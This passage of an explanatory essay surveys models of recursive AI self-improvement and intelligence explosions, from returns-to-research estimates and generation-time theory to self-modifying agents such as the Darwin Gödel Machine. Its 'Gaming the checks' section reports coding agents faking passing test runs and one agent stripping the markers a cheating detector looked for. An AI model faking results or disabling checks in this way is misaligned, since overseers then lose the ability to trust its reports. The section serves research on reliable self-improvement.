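AI labour changes the equation. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and *A* measures efficiency, so that doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and *R*^*λ* adds *λ* to the exponent:

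*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Progress speeds up in percentage terms if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, *r* is 1.2. If ideas get harder to find twice as quickly, so that *β* = 0.8, *r* falls to 0.8.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research here. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. This ratio is easy to confuse with the returns exponent, especially because many papers also label the ratio *r*. The two can have different values, but they rise above 1 at the same point. In the example with *β* = 0.4, the returns to research are 1.5 and the returns exponent is 1.2.

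Forethought illustrates the ratio with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the number of papers instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in theory becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last and slows down if it takes more.

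Sunehag draws much the same line in terms of work. He defines positive recursive gain as a system helping to create a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or for which the same resources bring a bigger improvement. In his definition, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from system to system. In the accelerating example, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers, but each paper takes half as much computation, so the work per doubling falls by a quarter. In the fizzling example, the work per doubling rises by half. As long as the hardware is fixed, less work means less time. When hardware and staff are growing, comparable improvements may arrive faster even though each takes more work than the last.

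Efficiency can rise a lot even while progress is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns to research are 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If the returns are 3 instead, progress speeds up, and the next three doublings take 19 days, 12 days and less than 8 days.

### Estimates of the returns to research

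Past human research offers some evidence on the ratio, because it doesn't matter here who does the research. The estimate is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is usually approximated by the number of researchers.

Forethought collects estimates of this kind, many of them by Epoch AI, for fields ranging from image recognition to chess. Most are near or above 1. It raises them by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, to reach a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stands still, because hardware was growing throughout the period. These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but they are about as large as the differences between the fields, and 1 is in the middle of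 the final range.

Tadepalli objects to treating research as a simple quantity of labour, where enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That would imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute.

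In the model, an explosion requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1, because the slower of the two eventually limits progress. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but progress is held up by the tasks people still do. Improving capability alone increases the number of tasks AI can do, but the same compute has to cover all of them, so the workforce never grows.

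For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four measures of algorithmic progress, which together imply a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew by about 2.4-fold a year, and the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts from the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023 and keeps only the 46% that comes from better software. The calculation then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much research a longer horizon automates. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting returns are 3.45.

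| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, in Forethought | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer chess, in Forethought | 0.8 | – |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning, in Forethought | 1.6 | – |
| AI software overall, with hardware fixed, by Forethought | – | 0.5–2 |
| Efficiency, by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability, by Tadepalli | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. This figure depends on the choice of ranges, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

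The capability estimate is high but uncertain. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, but GPT-5 did not perform that way on METR's tasks. It also assumes that the work of an AI laboratory resembles those tasks. The simulated median is 2.01, well below the headline figure.

The slower of the two returns has a simulated median of 0.99, and Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07. Ignoring duplicated effort, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the last at 1.07 and about 1% more at 0.99. These differences are so small that someone watching the first few doublings could not tell whether progress would speed up or slow down.

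According to Tadepalli, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also distinguishes capability from efficiency, but it concentrates on measuring elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Tadepalli instead derives elasticities from a model of research tasks, which requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data.

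### Experiments and compute

Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. Jones's model, with AI supplying all the labour, leaves out this experimental compute. Tadepalli's model also omits it, counting only the compute that runs the AI researchers, though Tadepalli calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

A small extension of the model shows how much it could matter. Suppose research output is *R* = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1−*a*), where *L* is AI labour, *E* is the amount of experimentation and *a* lies between 0 and 1. If labour grows while experiments stay fixed, the returns to research are multiplied by *a*. With *a* = 0.6, returns of 1.5 fall to 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, the lack of experiments limits progress even more, because beyond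 a certain point additional AI researchers would have no way to test their ideas.

Forethought gives several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments. In the previous example, if the compute needed per experiment falls at half the rate at which labour grows, returns rise back to 1.2. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the answer is clear, and work on prompts and harnesses, which need little compute. They could also learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

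These replies show ways around the problem, but not that those ways are sufficient. How easily research labour can replace compute is an empirical question, and the estimates Tadepalli cites range from not at all to quite easily.

Besides allowing more experiments, each new scale of computing may also open up a new set of easy discoveries, which researchers on fixed hardware would not get. Tadepalli reports a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving only about 2.6-fold. Using that remainder alone in Tadepalli's calculation would give returns on efficiency of about 0.1.

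This is probably too pessimistic about a company that stops at today's scale, since its researchers could still find changes that help at that scale. But it shows how much the estimates depend on what counts as software progress. Tadepalli's four measures of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the others combined.

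Thorstad argues more generally that one obstacle is enough to slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth does not change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. The remaining tenth does set a limit, but a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would be enormous, and it might help researchers work on the remaining tenth.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

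Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. In the same way, an improvement in AI's research ability amplifies itself if it leads to more than an equal improvement in the next development cycle. His reproduction number is

ℛ = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is the extra research productivity that an improvement could bring. Burtsev also calls this recursive gain, though he uses the term more narrowly than Sunehag. *χ* is the fraction that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. In an invented example with *a* = 3, *χ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 1.2, *aχ/σ* is 1.25, and improvements build on one another. If a backlog in human review lowers *χ* to 0.3, the result falls to 0.75 and the improvements die away,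 even though the AI is just as good.

In the simplest case, where capability is measured by the logarithm of efficiency and no benefit is lost along the way, ℛ equals Jones's ratio, *λ*/*β*. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold at 1. Burtsev's values for the future are illustrations, so he adds no new estimate of whether AI development is above or below the threshold.

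In the basic model, more money, people or compute speeds up progress without changing ℛ, because it strengthens the feedback and the growing difficulty equally. A well-funded laboratory can therefore make rapid progress that does not amplify itself, and a slower one may already have crossed the threshold unnoticed. Measured acceleration of the kind METR reported at Anthropic is compatible with either case. To tell which, one would have to know how much each improvement contributed to the next and how much harder the work had become.

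Burtsev also shows that crossing the threshold need not lead very far. If a research approach has a limit, progress gets harder as the limit gets closer, and ℛ eventually falls below 1 again. An intelligence explosion could therefore start and later stop, unless somebody finds a new approach with a higher limit.

Looking at one company at a time can also mislead. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.8 on its own and gains another 0.3 from the other's published work, shared tools and former employees. The total is then 1.1, so improvements amplify across the pair, although neither laboratory could sustain the process alone. This fits Chollet's emphasis on surroundings, except that here the surroundings help cause the explosion.

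### What AI researchers expect

The data leave the question open, so it helps to know what people who do this research think. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including academics and current and former staff of the leading AI companies. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of research, and finally does all of it. One of them, a professor, expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove the humans.

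The researchers agreed much less about what happens after that. They accepted that recursive improvement is possible, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This split is hard to interpret because company researchers see results that outsiders don't, but also work in places where belief in rapid progress is part of the culture.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal connections and recommendations. The counts show which views are common among people already interested in the subject, but they can't be generalized to the whole field.

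Ten interview participants also brought up the choice between using compute for research and using it to serve customers. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced systems for coding or research to themselves. A company that moved its chips from serving customers to research could run many more AI researchers and experiments without building new data centres. In Burtsev's basic model, this would speed up progress but not change the reproduction number.

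## How long one round takes and whether progress comes in jumps

The equations for returns to research treat improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Human or AI researchers find a better method and use it to build or change a system, and only then can the better system help with the research. Capability therefore rises in steps, staying flat during each round and increasing when it ends.

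A smooth curve describes stepwise progress well if the steps are short enough. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip round the loop takes about a tenth of a second, so people often don't hear the separate steps as the volume rises. A round of AI development can take months or years, and with steps that long, a smooth curve can misrepresent where the process is heading.

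Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It runs from when a system starts work on an improvement to when the improved system is ready to start on the next one.

### Three meanings of "jump"

If every round multiplies capability by 1.5 and takes six months, a system at level 2 reaches level 3 after six months and level 4.5 after a year. Each new release would be a jump in the everyday sense, but it wouldn't surprise anyone who had followed the earlier ones.

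If one round broke the trend and multiplied capability by 10, it would equal nearly three years of progress at the old pace, and forecasts based on earlier rounds would miss it.

Progress can also be very steep without a break in the trend. If each round took one month and still multiplied capability by 1.5, capability would rise about 130-fold in a year, even though the proportional gain was the same in every round. Someone who checked only once a year could easily mistake this for a break. So could someone who saw only public releases, if a company used several improved versions internally before releasing one.

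### From rounds to calendar time

To connect rounds with dates, Ord uses two sequences. *A*ₙ is capability after *n* rounds, and *T*ₙ is the length of round *n*. Each round adds an amount that depends on the capability already reached, and the date at which round *n* ends is the sum of all the round lengths so far:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

*t*ₙ = *T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ

He then asks when growth can be singular, meaning that it passes every finite level before some fixed date. It can't be singular if all rounds are equally long, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

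This is true however large the gains become. With a returns exponent of 2, the smooth equation took a system from level 2 to infinity in half a unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit and adds the square of the current level, the system goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is very fast, but the level is finite at every date. The smooth equation reaches infinity because every gain, however small, immediately speeds up the next one.

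Rounds that get shorter don't help either if they never fall below some minimum length. But if they shrink towards zero quickly enough, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. For example, if the first round takes 6 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 12 months. The table shows what happens from level 2 if each round multiplies capability by 1.5.

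| Month | Every round takes 6 months | Each round takes half as long as the last | Half as long, but never under 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10.5 | 3 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 12 | 4.5 | past every finite level | 10.1 |
| 24 | 10.1 | – | about 1,300 |

In the last column, growth speeds up for ten and a half months, then continues exponentially at 50% a month. Capability never becomes infinite, but after two years the system is about 130 times as capable as one whose rounds stayed at six months.

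Ord's theorem says that capability has a singularity if and only if two things are true:

- the generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

He calls these the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps, and the boundlessness condition. Meeting one by a wide margin does not help meet the other. Suppose rounds take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, but the gains also halve, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4. Infinitely many rounds then take place within a year, but a system that started at level 2 never gets past level 4. Or suppose round *n* takes 6/*n* months, so the first four rounds take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months. The rounds shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to stay finite. A thousand rounds take about 45 months and a million take about 86, and the total keeps growing without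 limit, so there can be no singularity, however large the gain per round.

If each round takes half as long as the one before, gaining a single point per round is enough for singular growth. Ord concludes that such growth depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds rather than on increasing the gain from each one.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

In the smooth equation, any returns exponent above 1 gives faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity. Other smooth equations can give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but only in a narrow range of cases. For example, if the speed of improvement is proportional to *A* log *A*, then *A* grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

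When improvement comes in rounds, growth that is faster than any exponential but doesn't reach a singularity becomes the normal case instead of a narrow range of cases. Growth is this fast whenever the gain per round rises more than proportionally with capability, even if the rounds stay equally long. A singularity also requires the generation time to fall towards zero, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could achieve this.

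Rising growth rates alone therefore do not show that a singularity is coming. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after a year and still finite at every later date. Under the usual equation, however, the same early growth would look like the approach to an infinite value.

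A doubling time can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round brings a larger gain. A loop that doubles capability in a one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in a two-second round. If every round took six months but the gains kept growing, the doubling time would fall towards zero without a singularity. Most published figures on AI progress, including METR's, are doubling times, so they cannot show whether rounds are getting shorter.

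### Solomonoff's model

The idea of rounds that shorten themselves goes back at least to the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as people do the research. Once artificial researchers match the human research community in size, there are twice as many researchers, and the cost halves in two years. Cheaper computing then pays for more artificial researchers, who make it cheaper still. He wrote this as two equations:

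d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *ac*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, including machines, *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1, and the constant *a* is about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving when *c* stays at 1. With *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11.11 years. With a hundredth they take 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with *R* = 1.

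Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would actually occur. He noted that such results usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of a series of radically new technologies. In the case with a tenth of the spending, he expected the research community to be at least 100 times as large after the 11 years.

Ord retells the model in rounds. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and the total comes to four years. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec set up a similar feedback, in which knowledge grows in proportion to computer speed. His later version, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), shows how little feedback the smooth equation needs. If d*x*/d*t* = *x* to the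 power (*n* + 1)/*n* and *x* starts at 1, the solution is

*x*(*t*) = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))ⁿ

which becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. An exponent of 2 gets there at time 1 and an exponent of 1.1 at time 10, so a weaker feedback only postpones the singularity. Moravec also found, as Ord relates, that the argument works if the speed of the *n*th generation of machines grows as *n*² but not if it grows only as *n*. The reason is the one given above for rounds of 6/*n* months, which shrink too slowly.

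As a forecast, the model is weak, because a faster chip designer still has to wait for a factory.

### How long the rounds take

AI can feed back into AI development through several loops, and one round takes far longer in some than in others. The rough figures below come from Ord and from Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025).

| Loop | What a round involves | Rough time |
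|---|---|---|
| Harness | Rewriting the tools, instructions and code around a model | Seconds upwards |
| Post-training | Generating data and fine-tuning an existing model | Days upwards, usually well under 3 months |
| Pretraining | Training a new model from scratch | About 3 months for the run alone |
| Chip technology | Bringing a new design into existing factories and making a stock of chips | Many months |
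| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |
| New chipmaking methods | Replacing today's most advanced way of printing circuits | Decades |

The fastest loop does not set the pace of overall progress. A model that keeps rewriting its own harness may complete many rounds in a day, but the model itself stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out soon. In terms of his theorem, the gains from this loop are bounded. Pretraining and chips have much more room for improvement, but their rounds are hard to shorten. Progress would realistically come in many small steps between occasional large ones.

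Forethought argues that these lags make an extremely sudden switch from human to AI-driven progress unlikely. It counts the switch as starting when an extra 1% of AI labour adds a tenth as much to the pace of progress as an extra 1% of human labour, and as ending when it adds nine-tenths as much. The switch could take anywhere from months to decades. Software should switch fastest, because the work is entirely virtual and there is plenty of data about it, followed by chip technology and then chip production.

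The lags also limit the benefit of faster thinking. Interviewees in a study of chip design guessed that an AI designer thinking 100 times as fast as people would speed up hardware progress only two to four times over the next year. Forethought adds, however, that if the software loop first produced far more capable AI, that AI could shorten the delays in chipmaking, and the slower loops might then start quite abruptly.

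### Retraining from scratch

The software loop is also delayed whenever an improvement requires training a new model. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how much this would slow an explosion. When he wrote it, a training run took about three months, and one to two years passed between major new models.

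His central guess is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half the time. Developers can achieve this with a sixth doubling if they use it to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time, instead of training a better one. Retraining so raises the requirement from five doublings to six, a delay of about 20%. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, it raises the requirement to two, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios most.

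The 20% figure assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also simulated AI taking over the research suddenly, while runs still last 100 days. With otherwise typical settings, software in the model then took 16 months to reach infinity instead of 5. With 30-day runs, it took 10 months. These times come from a deliberately simple spreadsheet and don't deserve much weight, but comparing them suggests that the length of a training run when AI takes over the research could matter a great deal.

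Improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient ways to run a model, would avoid the delay. But the argument relies on developers being able to keep shortening training runs. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that developers can't reduce further, which would end the singular part of the process. The two analyses are compatible if one reads Davidson's as describing the acceleration before that minimum.

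### Phases and ceilings

If rounds have a minimum length and each one still raises capability by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases. Before it starts, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate than before. Eventually growth slows and capability levels off below some limit.

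The last column of the table above shows the middle two of these phases, with the switch between them at month 10.5. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the curve would become a straight line once rounds reached their minimum length.

Nobody knows how far self-improvement could go, but Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if the odds were against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Energy and matter are also limited, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Even the best silicon chips and neural networks may fall far short of the best possible computers and algorithms. Training data leaves out much of what people know but have never put into words. Progress could stop even earlier because of some limitation in the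 AI that started it, or because the system becomes too large and complicated to keep improving.

Many limits could stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions might end at quite different levels. People who discuss superintelligence often assume that an explosion would stop only at those final limits and then treat the result as practically omniscient, but they need to justify that assumption.

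A ceiling may give little warning. In the standard equation for growth under a limit *K*,

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

a system that has come a tenth of the way to the ceiling still grows at nine-tenths of its original percentage rate. At the halfway point it has lost half of that rate, but by then only one more doubling remains.

The process could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year.

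### What early measurements can show

At month 10.5, the last two columns of the table are identical. Both systems have completed rounds of 6, 3 and 1.5 months and reached level 6.75. One system's level will go to infinity in six weeks, while the other's is about to settle into exponential growth, but you can't tell which is which from their records so far.

This is a simple case of a general problem that Ord describes. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and the speed of improvement, so later growth can make up for a slow period or offset a fast one. Without strong assumptions about that relationship, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. Returns above the threshold are only weak evidence for an explosion, and returns below it are only weak evidence against one. Near the threshold,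 measurements of intelligence are also far too noisy to settle the question.

He suggests watching how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far generation times can still fall, which is one reason he would like companies to report them. Generation times seem more promising to track, because a company can measure how long a training run takes without anyone first having to agree on how to measure intelligence.

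### Could one step be enormous?

So far each round has brought a gain much like the last. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky disagree about whether that will continue. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly weaker one and used it profitably. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his testable version of this prediction, which is that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

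Yudkowsky replies that a small change in design can make a huge difference to what a system can do. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain, but humans have reached the moon and chimpanzees have come nowhere near it. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers are trying to make their systems useful and will pick up any valuable general ability as soon as a weak version exists. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes useful weak versions exist, and the technology may not offer any.

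He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones and grows if it leads to 1.001. A tiny change can therefore turn a shrinking process into a growing one, but the speed of the growth depends on how long each generation takes. At 1.001, a thousand generations multiply the reaction by only about 2.7. A thousand generations pass within minutes in a reactor, whereas a thousand six-month rounds of AI development would take 500 years. Barely crossing the threshold would therefore lead to slow growth unless the rounds were very short or the gains per round soon increased. The chimpanzee comparison is the better argument for one enormous step, though it rests on a single case.

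Christiano's test is also an awkward measure of step size because it measures economic output. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep world output near its trend until very late. If that happens, the test could fail even if each model was only slightly better than the last.

Progress so far looks more like what Christiano describes, because the time horizon METR measures has risen through a long series of models since 2019. But people did most of the research in those years, and the dispute is mainly about what happens when AI does it.

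Progress in small steps could still leave little time. In a 2023 model, Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, and another one to twelve months to reach superintelligence. This forecast does not require a sudden jump. Over those three years, each new system would have to add an average of about 27 percentage points to the share of jobs AI could do if systems arrived yearly, or about two points if they arrived monthly.

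## Systems that change themselves

Rewriting a harness is the fastest of the loops, so researchers can watch eighty rounds in two weeks. By late 2026 they had published enough of these runs to show that a system commonly improves a lot in its early rounds and much less after that.

### What a system can alter

An AI agent can change its instructions and notes most easily, because they are plain text. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measures how efficiently agents turn experience into reusable material that later copies of them inherit. Some agents gained a lot and kept their gains, while others stayed near or below their starting level. The gains often carried over only partly to unfamiliar conditions, and the agent that ended up best was not always the one that improved most efficiently.

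The next layer is the harness's code. *PACE* (2026), a study of small models with frozen weights, found that rewriting the prompts often stopped helping while some kinds of error remained. Changing the control code could still help then, but small models sometimes wrote code edits that caused serious failures. PACE changes the code only after prompt changes stop helping, and it tests each edit before keeping it.

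The weights hold what the model has learned, so changing them can add abilities that better instructions cannot. The usual way to change them is further training, though in the experiment The Rio Times described, a model edited its own weights directly.

The deepest part of itself that a system can change is the procedure it uses to find, test and keep its changes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls improvement at this level strong self-improvement. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved it.

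### Proof before change

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system that could rewrite all of its own code, including its improvement procedure, and would never make a change for the worse. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The machine starts with an ordinary strategy for solving problems. As *The New AI* explains, the machine also runs a proof searcher, which works from axioms. These describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, what is known about its environment, and the quantity it should maximise, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher can write a program to replace any part of the machine's software. The machine runs this program only after proving that switching to it now is better than carrying on as before.

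The proof has to show that making the change now is better than waiting, since the machine might find an even better rewrite later. The machine can also rewrite its own proof searcher. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber argues that this total self-reference makes the machine optimal. However, the guarantee is relative to the axioms. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine could prove that a change is good when it is actually harmful.

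Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. For example, a coding agent might consider giving itself a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the agent's underlying model was trained, and a tool that works well in one setup may hinder the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove how a model with billions of weights will respond. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that works on self-improving AI, calls the demand for proof impractical in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

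Self-modification also has limits in principle. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether it is an improvement. Some improvements may still be provable, but a machine that required proof would miss many useful changes that are not. A result by the logician Martin Löb also implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so a machine cannot fully certify a successor that reasons the way it does.

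### Testing instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They began with a single coding agent, built on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and deliberately kept it simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Each round then had four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best odds, but every agent has some chance.
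2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were mundane. One agent gave itself a tool that replaces specific text in a file instead of the whole file, and many later improvements built on that tool. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

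Two comparisons show which parts of the method mattered. In the first, the original agent kept doing all the editing even as newer agents improved, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. In the second, each agent replaced the one before it, and a single bad edit made all later progress harder. With the archive, the search could recover from bad edits and even make use of them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

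The agents could rewrite the code they worked with, but much of the system stayed fixed, including the model's weights, the tests, and the rules for the archive and for choosing which agents became parents. Human designers had also written the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change.

### Gaming the checks

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a test run in which every test passed, without having run anything. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the loop for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this. Their software added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in text that the model had written itself showed that the tool use was made up.

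One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers that the detector looked for. The researchers had already hidden the detection code because agents cheated more often when they could see it, but hiding it did not prevent all cheating.

Sakana AI, which developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with researchers at the University of British Columbia, lists similar failures from two years of building such systems. Some changes passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and some agents found shortcuts around their constraints. The company calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement. A system that relies on tests can accept a change because it raises the score, without proof that the change serves the system's stated goal, which the Gödel machine would have required.

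### Writing its own training data

None of the agents in these experiments retrained its underlying model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tried to get a model to do this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of things that follow from the text. It then trains on that material and answers questions about the passage without access to the text. When the answers improve, the researchers train the model to write more material of that kind, so its study material gradually becomes more useful.

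After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Adding study material it had written before SEAL training raised this to 39.7%, and using material it wrote after two rounds of SEAL raised it to 47.0%. With material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, it scored 46.3%. On a small set of visual puzzles chosen to be solvable with the right training, SEAL raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%.

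The main problem is forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, because all its knowledge is stored in the same weights and each update can disturb what it learned before. An agent can delete a bad note it has saved, but undoing an old weight update without losing the later ones is much harder. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, so it is limited to material for which someone can supply them.

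*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) combines retraining with changes to the harness. The system rejects a training update if performance on a set of reference tests falls by more than a small margin, which offers some protection against forgetting. It also keeps a record of failed experiments to avoid repeating them. When progress stops, it changes what it measures, because the model may have reached its limit or the tests may no longer reveal what it gets wrong.

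### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that produced its instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another, here called the improver, that proposes changes. The improver can rewrite any of the program's code, including its own. The underlying model is still frozen, and people still set the tests and, in the main experiments, the way parents are chosen.

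The researchers ran each experiment five times and reported the median. On Polyglot, 80 rounds raised the success rate from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was designed for coding. In another experiment, the system predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and its accuracy rose from 0% to 71% over 100 rounds. The first agent scored 0% only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. But when the improver could not change, the median stayed at 0%, so the original improver usually failed to fix even this error.

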